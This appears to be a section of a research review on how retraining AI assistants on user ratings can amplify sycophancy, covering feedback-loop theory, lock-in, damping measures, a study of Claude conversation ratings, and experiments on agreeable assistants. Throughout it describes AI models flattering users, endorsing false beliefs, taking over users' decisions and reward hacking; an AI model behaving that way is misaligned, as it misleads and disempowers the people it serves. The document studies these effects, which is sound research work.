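In the simplest feedback loop, the model writes answers, users favour some of them, and the next model is trained on those. Ferbach and colleagues analyse this loop under strong assumptions: users' tastes never change, users are more likely to pick outputs with higher reward, and each new model reproduces the distribution of picks perfectly. They prove that the average reward then rises in every round, by an amount that depends on how much the rewards of different outputs vary. This variation shrinks until only the outputs with the highest reward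 remain. The process is slower when users choose from fewer answers. If they chose between two at a time, the first round in the worked example would raise the agreeable share to 24% instead of 29%.

This loop runs even without selection bias, when every user rates every answer, as long as people on average favour one kind of answer. Selection bias can also drive it. For example, if users who like agreement are more likely to rate, their ratings can create a spurious reward gap in favour of agreement, and retraining compounds that gap just as it would a real one.

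Repeated retraining can also strengthen useful tendencies. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that a small model's performance on planning problems more than doubled within five generations of training on its own successful solutions. In that experiment, an automatic check determined whether each plan worked. The paper warns that when users choose the training examples, the developer is in effect training on a reward function that nobody wrote down and that may be difficult to control.

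The reward model adds a further complication because it also learns from the policy's answers. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) treat the two as players in a game. The policy moves first by producing answers, and the reward model then adjusts to feedback on them. Ordinary training improves the policy against the current reward model but doesn't account for how the policy's answers will change later versions of that model. The paper derives the exact term that this leaves out. Without it, a policy can settle on answers that the reward model overrates, and the feedback on those answers can reinforce the error. The analysis assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to the data, which isn't generally true of large neural networks. In the paper's small simulations, the failure was most likely when the reward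 model was too simple to represent what people valued.

Retraining can also amplify a tendency by changing who uses the assistant. Suppose half of an assistant's users give agreeable answers 0.5 more reward than other answers, and the other half give them 0.5 less. The average gap is zero, so training doesn't change the share of agreeable answers. Now suppose half of the users who dislike agreeable answers stop using the product. Those who like them make up two-thirds of the remaining users, and the average gap rises to about 0.17, although no one's preferences have changed. The next model is more agreeable, which may cause more of the users who want candour to leave.

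This loop depends on selection, since it runs only if displeased users leave more readily than pleased ones. A developer can't stop it by getting a rating from every user, because the people whose opinions are missing have already left. The loop could also push in the opposite direction, toward bluntness, if a blunt assistant drives away users who dislike it.

The remaining loop works by changing users' own views and habits. People who talk to an assistant every day may come to expect its tone or adopt its opinions, and their later ratings then reflect the influence of earlier versions. This loop does not depend on selection either, so it could occur even if users rated every conversation honestly.

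### What the theory of recommender systems adds

Researchers encountered these loops earlier in recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products a person sees. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) separates two effects that are often confused. It uses "filter bubble" for the system's narrow selection of what to show, and "echo chamber" for the shift in a user's interests that results from seeing that selection. The paper models how a user's interest in each item responds to exposure, and gives sufficient conditions for that interest to become extreme over time.

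Its simulations pair such users with several standard algorithms for choosing items. According to the summary in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), showing some items at random and drawing on a large pool of candidates both slow the process. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent of one another, whereas many real recommenders infer one person's tastes from those of similar people.

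*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) examines the data used for retraining. Once a recommender is running, people's clicks partly reflect what it showed them, so a system that retrains on clicks is learning partly from the effects of its own recommendations. In the paper's simulations, this made users' behaviour more alike without making the users better off. The paper also warns researchers against testing algorithms on such data, since a recommender can look accurate by predicting choices that an earlier recommender caused.

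The loops could be stronger in chat assistants than in recommenders, because an assistant writes the content it offers. If it stops correcting users, corrections disappear from the product, whereas musicians keep recording jazz even if a recommender neglects it. The loops could also be weaker, because developers mostly train one assistant on everyone's feedback, while a recommender learns about each person separately. One person's tastes therefore have less influence on the assistant, but any narrowing would affect all users.

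### Lock-in between a model and its users

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a model and its users change each other. In its theoretical setup, the model produces a finite number of kinds of output. Users choose the outputs closest to their current taste, the developer retrains the model on those choices, and the users' shared taste drifts towards the model's average output. If the developer retrains only on the chosen outputs, any kind of output can end up as the only one the model produces. Wei and colleagues prove that a kind with a large enough head start, both in the model's output and in users' tastes, will take over completely.

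They illustrate this with an image generator that initially drew ten classes of object about equally often. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, more than 95% of the images were of aeroplanes after 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. One class came to dominate regardless of how quickly the users' tastes drifted, so the feedback loop through the training data caused most of the effect in this simulation.

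A feedback loop can go wrong even when no one likes flattery. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who only want to know the truth. One assistant and $N-1$ users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes independent, slightly inaccurate measurements. The assistant combines the users' opinions, giving each a weight $\lambda_1$, and every user gives the assistant's estimate a weight $\lambda_2$. Users mistakenly treat this estimate as new evidence, although it already contains their own opinions. They count the same evidence twice and report the result, and the assistant learns from it again.

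Qiu and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on the product $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$. Everyone converges on the truth if it is 1 or less, but the group becomes certain of something false if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both about 0.1. A product with millions of users won't necessarily cross this threshold, because people and systems may give each opinion less weight as the number of users grows. The proof also leaves out fact-checking and anything the assistant learns independently of its users, both of which move beliefs towards the truth.

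The same team looked for signs of lock-in in a public log of about 838,000 conversations with GPT models. When the site switched to a newer version, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster, or rise more slowly, than before. Over the longer term, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. In an analysis that followed individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. The team calls the evidence early-stage. A new version can also change what people talk about for reasons unrelated to its training on earlier users, so even a clear drop would not prove that the full feedback loop caused it.

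### When retraining settles down

A feedback loop doesn't always grow without limit, and *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard framework for asking when it will. A prediction is performative if it influences the thing it predicts, as when a forecast of a bank's failure causes a run on the bank. The framework lets the data depend on the deployed model in any way, so it can describe users who leave as well as users who change their minds. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining it on that data gives the same model back.

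Whether a tendency levels off or keeps growing depends on how strongly each version of the model influences the next. Suppose a developer sets the length of answers to whatever users ask for, and users ask for 100 words plus half the length they are used to. Starting from zero, successive versions write 100, 150 and 175 words, and the length eventually settles at 200. If users instead asked for 100 words plus the full length they were used to, each version would write 100 words more than the last, without limit.

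Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that the model's error is a smooth function of its parameters with a single minimum, and that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If the data respond weakly enough, relative to how sharply the error curves around its minimum, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model. If they respond too strongly, it may not converge. Language models don't have a single minimum, so the result suggests which factors matter for them but doesn't guarantee convergence.

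Convergence also doesn't mean that the model serves users well. In the example, a developer who sees that length has settled at 200 words knows that users are getting the length they now ask for, but not whether 100 words would have served them better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the best available one, and describes a case in which retraining converges on the worst. A rating system can therefore appear to work well, with steady approval from version to version, even after the model has drifted a long way.

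*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It studies cases in which outcomes depend partly on the deployed model, linearly, and partly on a signal that the model doesn't affect. Even if that signal is weak and the model's influence is strong, retraining recovers the signal's direction, provided the developer normalises or regularises each update suitably. The paper also shows that two consecutive updates are enough to measure the strength of the feedback. In the example of answer length, the first update added 100 words and the second added 50, so the feedback strength is one half, and the developer could calculate the eventual total increase of 200 words in advance. This is harder in practice, because ratings are noisier and several things change at once between versions.

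### What damps a loop

The table below takes the worked example and adds one brake at a time. All the figures are calculated from invented assumptions.

| Arrangement | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each round starts from the last model | 29% | 40% | 53% | 65% | 100% |
| The same, but an accuracy reward gives other answers 0.3 | 23% | 27% | 31% | 36% | 100% |
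| Half of each round's training examples come from the original model | 25% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 32% |
| Users tire, and the reward gap shrinks to zero as the share nears 50% | 29% | 37% | 42% | 45% | 50% |
| Every round is tied to the original model | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

A fixed reference model is the most dependable of these brakes, but it keeps the share steady only while the reward gap stays the same. If a new reward model doubled the gap to 1, the share would rise to 40% even with the original model as the reference. Training experiments support the basic contrast between a fixed reference and one that is updated each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, trained models to favour their own recent answers over the initial model's. Traits such as superstitious optimism grew reliably when each round continued from the previous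 round's model, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the initial model.

Restarting also discards whatever useful things the model learned in the last round. And developers don't always apply the penalty. Lambert notes that it has become less common as the field has moved towards training on problems with checkable answers, and that many developers of reasoning models turn it off entirely.

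Retraining can correct a reward model's mistakes if the new labels are trustworthy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found in simulations that reward hacking decreased over four rounds. This seems to contradict Gauthier and colleagues' theory, in which errors reinforce themselves, but in these simulations a larger model, standing in for human judges, labelled every pair of answers by one consistent standard. The best results came from keeping the data from all earlier rounds. Each round therefore exposed errors and provided the data to correct them. Voluntary ratings won't necessarily do this, because users may not rate the answers that the reward model overrates, or may like them.

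Keeping some older or independent data in the mix has a similar effect to a fixed reference. In the table, the share levels off at 32% because half of the examples always pull it back towards 20%. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough fixed reference data, the model and its users reach the same end state wherever they start. Their proof requires reference data to make up more than five-sixths of each round even if users choose almost at random, and more than 99% if users are moderately decisive. This is a worst-case condition, though, and in their image experiment 90% was enough to keep all ten classes close to equal, even though users' choices were much more decisive than that.

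Other reward signals can slow the loop, but they stop it only if they are strong enough. An accuracy reward that favours the other answers by 0.3 reduces the advantage of agreeable ones to 0.2, so their share still climbs towards the same end point, but more slowly. A reward of 0.5 would hold the share at 20%, and a larger one would reduce it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that prevents training from increasing such agreement. In this example, that penalty is also 0.5. Applying it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

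The way a developer combines competing signals also matters. Adding the scores together produces a single ranking, and repeated training pushes the model towards whatever ranks highest. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proves that choosing training data with several different rewards can instead preserve a stable mixture of answers. Suppose users who favour agreement by 0.5 choose half of the training examples, and reviewers who favour correction by 0.5 choose the other half. When agreeable answers are rare, the users' choices raise their share by about 65% while the reviewers' choices cut it by only 39%, so the share grows overall. When agreeable answers are common, corrections gain in the same way, and the two kinds settle at equal shares. In the paper's experiments, however, diversity declined quickly when one objective dominated.

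Finally, users may tire of flattery. Roe and colleagues note that people may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, and praise in every answer soon carries no information. In the table, this fatigue stops the rise at 50%, still two and a half times the original share. Fatigue can limit the rise only if the users who are fed up keep using the product and rating its answers. If they leave, the remaining raters are those who still enjoy the praise. Users may also grow used to the praise, in which case an ordinary answer may begin to seem cold and the reward gap can widen.

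## What observed ratings show about who rates and what they approve

Whether loops like these favour flattery in a real product depends on which users rate its answers and which answers they approve. Companies publish little about the ratings their assistants receive, but researchers have studied voluntary ratings in online shops for about two decades.

### Online reviews

Shoppers' ratings usually form a J-shaped distribution, with some one-star ratings, hardly any in the middle and many five-star ones. Between 72% and 78% of Amazon's ratings for books, DVDs and videos in 2005 were four or five stars. The dip in the middle appeared even for products that averaged about three stars, so few of the people who rated them gave a rating near the average.

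The J-shaped distribution of ratings disappeared when everyone in an experiment had to review the same music CD. Nine in ten gave it between two and four stars, only 3% gave it five, and the average was significantly lower than the CD's average on Amazon. Two kinds of selection can account for the difference. People who expect to dislike a CD don't buy or review it, and buyers with strong feelings are more likely to write a review than those who thought it was all right. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

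Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, isolated the effect of choosing what to review. They asked about 300 students to review a restaurant or a book. Some had to review the last one they had visited or read, while others picked one they had reviewed before or would be most likely to review. Everyone had experienced what they reviewed, so the groups differed only in how much choice they had. Ratings of the last restaurant or book were most often four stars, while ratings of the chosen ones clustered at the extremes.

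The same team found signs of this choice in more than 280 million reviews from 25 websites. On average, 56.5% of occasional reviewers' ratings of a Yelp restaurant were one or five stars, compared with 36.1% of frequent reviewers' ratings of the same restaurant. Even the first review of a book or restaurant tended to be extreme, so reviewers weren't just copying one another. This makes the comparison with chat more apt, because chat users don't see other people's ratings.

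People with strong feelings are usually more likely to leave a rating, but the resulting ratings don't always skew positive. Ratings were more positive on websites where each person wrote few reviews, but within Yelp, occasional reviewers were harsher than frequent ones. In its summary of the study, Columbia Business School says that people with favourable opinions are much more likely to post a review. That fits many of the websites but fits Yelp less well, so a developer can't assume that a chat product's ratings lean in either direction.

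Averages of self-selected ratings can also be nearly useless for comparing products. Schoenmueller and colleagues asked 146 people to rate popular songs, whether or not they would otherwise have reviewed them. Across 39 songs, the survey averages explained 17% of the variation in Amazon sales rank, while the averages of Amazon reviews explained 0.4%.

Thumbs buttons have no middle option, so their ratings can't form a J-shaped distribution. Users who find an answer merely adequate may not rate it.

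### Ratings of Claude conversations

Much of the public evidence on what chat users approve comes from a single study of Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, sampled 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They used Claude models to look for three ways in which an assistant might leave people less in charge of their lives:

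- It might distort a user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion that someone is following them.
- It might distort a user's values, for example by pronouncing a partner "toxic" when the user has asked for a verdict.
- It might distort a user's actions, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

The study measures the potential for these distortions, because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. The models graded this potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, more than 95% of their grades were within one step of a human's. That standard is lenient because the main results count only moderate and severe cases, so a one-step error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation is counted.

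Severe cases are rare. In a separate random sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The risk to beliefs came mostly from Claude sycophantically endorsing what the user already thought, and Claude rarely made things up.

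Of all the rated interactions, 79.8% had a thumbs-up. That figure alone doesn't show how satisfied Claude's users were. The share of all conversations that satisfied the user would be 92% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and 57% if satisfied users were three times as likely to rate.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions had higher approval than this baseline in all three cases. The pattern was consistent across topics, so topic doesn't explain it.

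Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was again above the baseline when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but substantially below it when Claude had influenced them to act against their own values or make judgements that weren't really theirs.

That contrast arises partly because the classifier often recognises a distorted action by the user's regret, in remarks such as "it wasn't me", and people who regret sending a message are unlikely to give a high rating to the assistant that wrote it. People who have come to believe in a conspiracy, however, usually don't think anyone has misled them. Users therefore penalise the harm they notice before they rate, and a reward model trained on their ratings would do little to discourage the rest.

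### Approval without a comparison

Each user rated only the conversation they had, and no one knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious one. The ratings therefore don't establish that users prefer answers that distort their beliefs or take over their decisions. Each rating also applies to the whole conversation, so it may reflect something other than the passage the classifier flagged.

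The pattern could arise even if no user preferred flagged answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of the people who rate are trusting and half are sceptical. Whatever Claude writes, trusting users press thumbs-up 90% of the time and sceptics 70%. Trusting users more often ask Claude to decide for them, so the classifier flags 8% of their rated conversations and 2% of the sceptics'. Approval is then 86% in flagged conversations and 80% overall.

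Selection bias could produce the same gap. The odds of approval are about 6.1 in the flagged conversations and 4 overall. Even if both kinds of conversation were equally satisfying, this gap would appear if $p_1/p_0$, the rate at which satisfied users leave ratings divided by the rate for dissatisfied users, were about one and a half times as high for the flagged kind. Long conversations add another form of selection, because many of the severe cases ran to dozens of exchanges and users who disliked the first few answers had probably left by then.

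The finding does weaken the reassuring idea that users notice such answers and mark them down. Sharma and colleagues argue that approval should have been lower if people had found these answers obviously unpleasant. To learn whether people prefer them, researchers have to show comparable people different answers to the same request and collect a rating from everyone.

### A rising trend with several possible causes

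The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the period, most sharply from around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't conclude that the new models were more sycophantic. The rise took several months, and a change in the model alone should have caused a jump at release.

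A shift in topics explains at most part of the rise in flagged conversations. Personal topics such as mental health and relationships made up a growing share of the ratings, and software a shrinking one, but flagged conversations also became more common within the riskier topics. Signs of vulnerability in users also increased substantially. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or vulnerable people may have become a larger share of those who rate. A new model can also attract different users, prompt different people to rate and change how they behave, all at the same time.

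Another possibility is that better models gave people fewer failures to complain about, so that personal conversations made up more of the ratings that remained. The monthly approval figures allow a rough check. Approval rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. If the only change was that some complaints about failures disappeared, the total number of ratings fell by about a tenth:

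$$\frac{75.7}{83.7} \approx 0.90.$$

The same number of flagged conversations would then make up a slightly larger share, for example 4.4% instead of 4%. That difference is too small to explain a sharp increase. The effect could be larger if users had also stopped giving a thumbs-up to code that simply worked.

The rated data can't separate these explanations. The researchers drew about 43,000 interactions from each full month, so the sample sizes don't show whether the number of people rating changed. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, which left no unrated conversations from 2024 to compare with the rated ones.

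The study also correlates topics' monthly popularity, measured as their share of the ratings, with their number of flagged conversations. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Correlations this strong can easily arise from 14 monthly figures if both quantities trend steadily for unrelated reasons. A topic's share could also rise even if users disliked flagged answers in every topic, as long as they disliked them less in that topic than in others.

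### Testing a reward model

High approval affects training only if the reward model learns to favour the answers that received it. To test one of Anthropic's reward models, Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 invent 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a distorting answer. They told a smaller Claude model to be as validating and directive as possible, and kept 360 of the conversations that most often led it to give such an answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each conversation without those instructions, and another model judged which answers supported the distortion.

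The test, known as best-of-N sampling, keeps whichever of $N$ answers the reward model scores highest. Suppose a fifth of the answers to a prompt are distorting. If the reward model always scored distorting answers above the rest, the answer kept would be distorting with probability $1 - 0.8^N$, which is 89% when $N$ is 10. If its scores were unrelated to distortion, that probability would be 20% at any $N$.

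Anthropic's reward model behaved much more like the indifferent one. Choosing answers by its scores didn't change the rate of distorting answers much. The model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, so the result doesn't show what a reward model trained only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would do. But it suggests that a preference visible in raw ratings won't necessarily carry over to a reward model trained for broader aims.

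The flat average may also hide differences between prompts, like those Shapira and colleagues found in other reward models. Anthropic's model clearly favoured the flagged answer in some cases. In one, a tired user who hadn't eaten and had a report due asked the assistant to decide what to do next. An answer that ordered the user to stop and eat scored 0.84, while one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user scored −0.14.

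Many people would agree with the reward model's choice there, and being told to have lunch is a mild form of disempowerment. The judge sometimes rated answers with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best", and sometimes for no apparent reason. This makes it harder to tell whether the reward model was failing to penalize harmful answers or rewarding clear ones.

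### Feedback in the text of conversations

Users who never rate an answer may still write that it was wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in the text of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with various models. They read 223 conversations and found feedback in 77. Only 9 of the 101 remarks they counted were positive.

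A language model then searched the whole collection and extracted 173,859 examples of feedback, with about 15 negative for each positive. In a test against the human reading, only 43% of what the model marked as feedback was correct, and it found only 58% of the real cases. But the human reading also found far more negative feedback than positive, at about ten to one.

Claude's users, by contrast, gave about four thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. The products and their users differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast may also reflect how people give feedback, as well as how good the answers are. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical use. Pressing thumbs-down doesn't normally improve the current answer, so it lacks the advantage of a written correction.

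Praise also comes disproportionately from particular kinds of conversation. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random, and the examples they read included users thanking the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, where many people come to test models, some of the praise was meant to encourage the model to keep breaking its rules. Requests that led to praise were of lower quality than average in LMSYS but of higher quality in WildChat, a log of more everyday use. Whether a model trained towards praised answers learns good work or bad habits could therefore depend on which log it is trained on.

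Refusals explained little of the criticism. They made up less than 3% of answers in both logs and were about as common before criticism as before praise. Meta's reward model penalised some proper refusals, but it also counted every answer without a heart as negative.

### Whether the text helps in training

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 of the positive examples. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals between 69% and 81.5% of the time. But the originals had been trained only to continue text, not to converse, so almost any collection of decent chats might have improved them.

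Liu and colleagues trained two small models towards answers that had drawn praise and away from answers that had drawn criticism. Mistral-7B, which started with very low scores, improved. Vicuna-7B could already hold a conversation, and its scores barely changed on a set of short questions and fell on a harder set based on real requests.

They also had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the criticised answers to address the user's complaint, then trained the small models on the rewrites. On the harder questions, this worked less well in all four comparisons than letting GPT-4o-mini answer from scratch. Conversations picked at random also gave slightly or clearly better results on those questions than conversations with complaints.

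Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that the feedback is too noisy to be useful. They had models revise answers that users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. On 1,000 real examples, seeing it raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a larger model and from 26% to 53% for a smaller one. But an AI judge tended to prefer the revisions made without the criticism. Even when only the revision made with the criticism had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Language models also graded the benchmarks that Liu and colleagues used, so a similar bias may have hidden some of the benefit of user feedback.

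The real examples are weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. An answer counted as fixed if it did what the user asked for in the remark, which favors a model that has read the remark. The automatic verdicts also agreed poorly with a human's on these examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got much better agreement in an experiment where they planted the errors, so they knew the right correction. A remark explaining the fix raised the larger model's success from 86% to 96%, while a bare statement that something was wrong raised it to 90%. The smaller model's success rose from 49% to 81% with the explanation and to 60% with the bare statement. A thumbs-down resembles the bare statement, so it carries some useful information but much less than a sentence of explanation.

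These findings concern revising a single answer, and the experiments didn't train a model on the feedback. Training raises a further problem, because only 47.9% of the real remarks contained advice that should apply to everyone with the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says they want a vegan one, a model trained on that correction might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

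Text also leaves out people who don't notice a mistake, or who notice it but don't mention it. For example, in a sample of 100 conversations from a 2019 chatbot collection, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 cases in which the user gave feedback. A developer who assumed that silent users were satisfied would have counted most of those errors as good answers.

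## Whether people favour agreement when everyone is asked to rate

Claude's users may have approved of harmful conversations because people like such answers, or the ratings may reflect which users chose to rate. Experiments can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a more or less agreeable assistant and asking everyone for a rating. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and because everyone rates, the scores aren't distorted by who chooses to rate. If the more agreeable assistant scores higher, these participants preferred it.

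Some selection remains, because participants signed up for paid studies, mostly through the recruitment website Prolific, and researchers exclude some of them afterwards. The result also depends on whether researchers compare the agreeable assistant with one that criticises the user, one that takes no side, or an ordinary commercial model.

### Agreement against criticism

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often AI models already agree with users. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts, which were requests for personal advice, Reddit posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts. They report that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and a chart reproduced by The Decoder, a technology news site, shows that this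 is a difference in percentage points. People endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests and the average model in about 87%, more than twice as often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested whether people like being agreed with. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum and read a reply that either sided with them or said they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of live chat.

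People rated the agreeable replies higher in all three experiments. On a seven-point quality scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points in the two experiments with imagined disputes and 0.46 in the one with a live chat. Participants also trusted the agreeable model more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. But those who read agreeable replies came away surer that they had been right and less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, half apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read criticism.

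A 0.46-point difference is a modest preference. The paper's margin of error implies that individual ratings in the live chat had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If so, a randomly chosen person from the agreeable group would give a higher rating than one from the critical group about 59% of the time.

Warmth doesn't seem to explain the preference for agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement, and a friendly, human-like style did not significantly change the quality ratings. They had no neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval, so the gap in ratings may reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of agreement.

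Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in political conversations. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with a chatbot that affirmed their view, one that questioned it, or one with no special instructions, while a control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

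People preferred the affirming chatbot to the disagreeable one and chose it when they could. They saw it as unbiased, although it had instructions to take their side, and saw the disagreeable one as highly biased. The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts made people's views more extreme and more certain. If ratings follow enjoyment, a reward model trained on them would learn to favour validation, and the ratings would give little indication that the facts were slanted.

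Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later added the missing neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled assistants, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, all given the same instructions on tone. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

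The same team followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those who had an assistant each held 12 conversations with it. The agreeable assistant continued to receive higher helpfulness ratings, and its users felt increasingly understood by it. The study therefore found no sign, at least over three weeks, that people tire of flattery in a way that could slow a feedback loop.

Rathje and colleagues also found that affirming chatbots led people to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, and their agreeable assistant did not leave people more certain of their views than the neutral one did. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), by Batista and Griffiths, 105 people who used an ordinary GPT model while trying to discover a hidden rule did become more confident between their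 first and third rounds, though practice may explain some of the increase.

### Agreement against an ordinary assistant

A developer who trains on ratings starts from the current model, which already agrees with people a good deal. The effect of training depends on whether agreeing even more would raise the model's ratings further, and the evidence suggests it would not.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, one was told to flatter mildly, one was told to flatter strongly, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy first while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction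 and 0.52 lower for trust. But the objective version did best of the four in a separate test where the user keeps insisting on a wrong answer. It ended up with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the strongly flattering one.

Neither of the flattering versions got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

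A much larger experiment found that extra sycophancy lowered approval. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning, and the sycophantic one was 59 points more likely. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. When their choice had real consequences, they were also less willing to use it for a later decision, although the evidence for this was weaker.

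Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that existing models may already be near users' "bliss point" (the amount of validation people like best). They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average one, and that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. An unchecked feedback loop across the industry should have made newer models more sycophantic, though developers who noticed the problem may have been counteracting it.

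Obvious flattery can also reduce trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, had 100 people answer three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version built to agree with whatever they suggested. Everyone had to consult the model on the first question and could ignore it after that. In the ordinary group, 47 of 50 people used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of 50 in the other group. Among the people who kept following the flattering version and never learned the right answers, nearly all still called it unreliable, mostly because it agreed with them.

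Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated. An assistant that repeats the user's guess is useless for a factual question, whereas someone describing a quarrel may want support. The study also excluded 41% of participants, some because the flattering model had given accurate answers instead of agreeing. Excluding people based on what happened during the experiment can make the groups differ despite random assignment.

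Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. Participants found a model less authentic and less trustworthy when it complimented them and also shifted its position towards theirs. They trusted it more when it shifted its position in a neutral tone. Ratings from people like these would therefore discourage gushing praise but reward neutrally worded agreement, which is harder for a developer to detect.

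In these experiments, researchers wrote instructions telling a model to flatter, and users disliked some of the results. Training on ratings could produce forms of agreement that users like better than any in these studies, so the idea of a bliss point gives developers only limited reassurance.

### Agreement in annotators' choices

The best-known evidence that people favour flattery comes from annotators. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as politeness and truthfulness, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature influenced the choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though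 not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Even the strongest features changed that likelihood by only about 6 percentage points.

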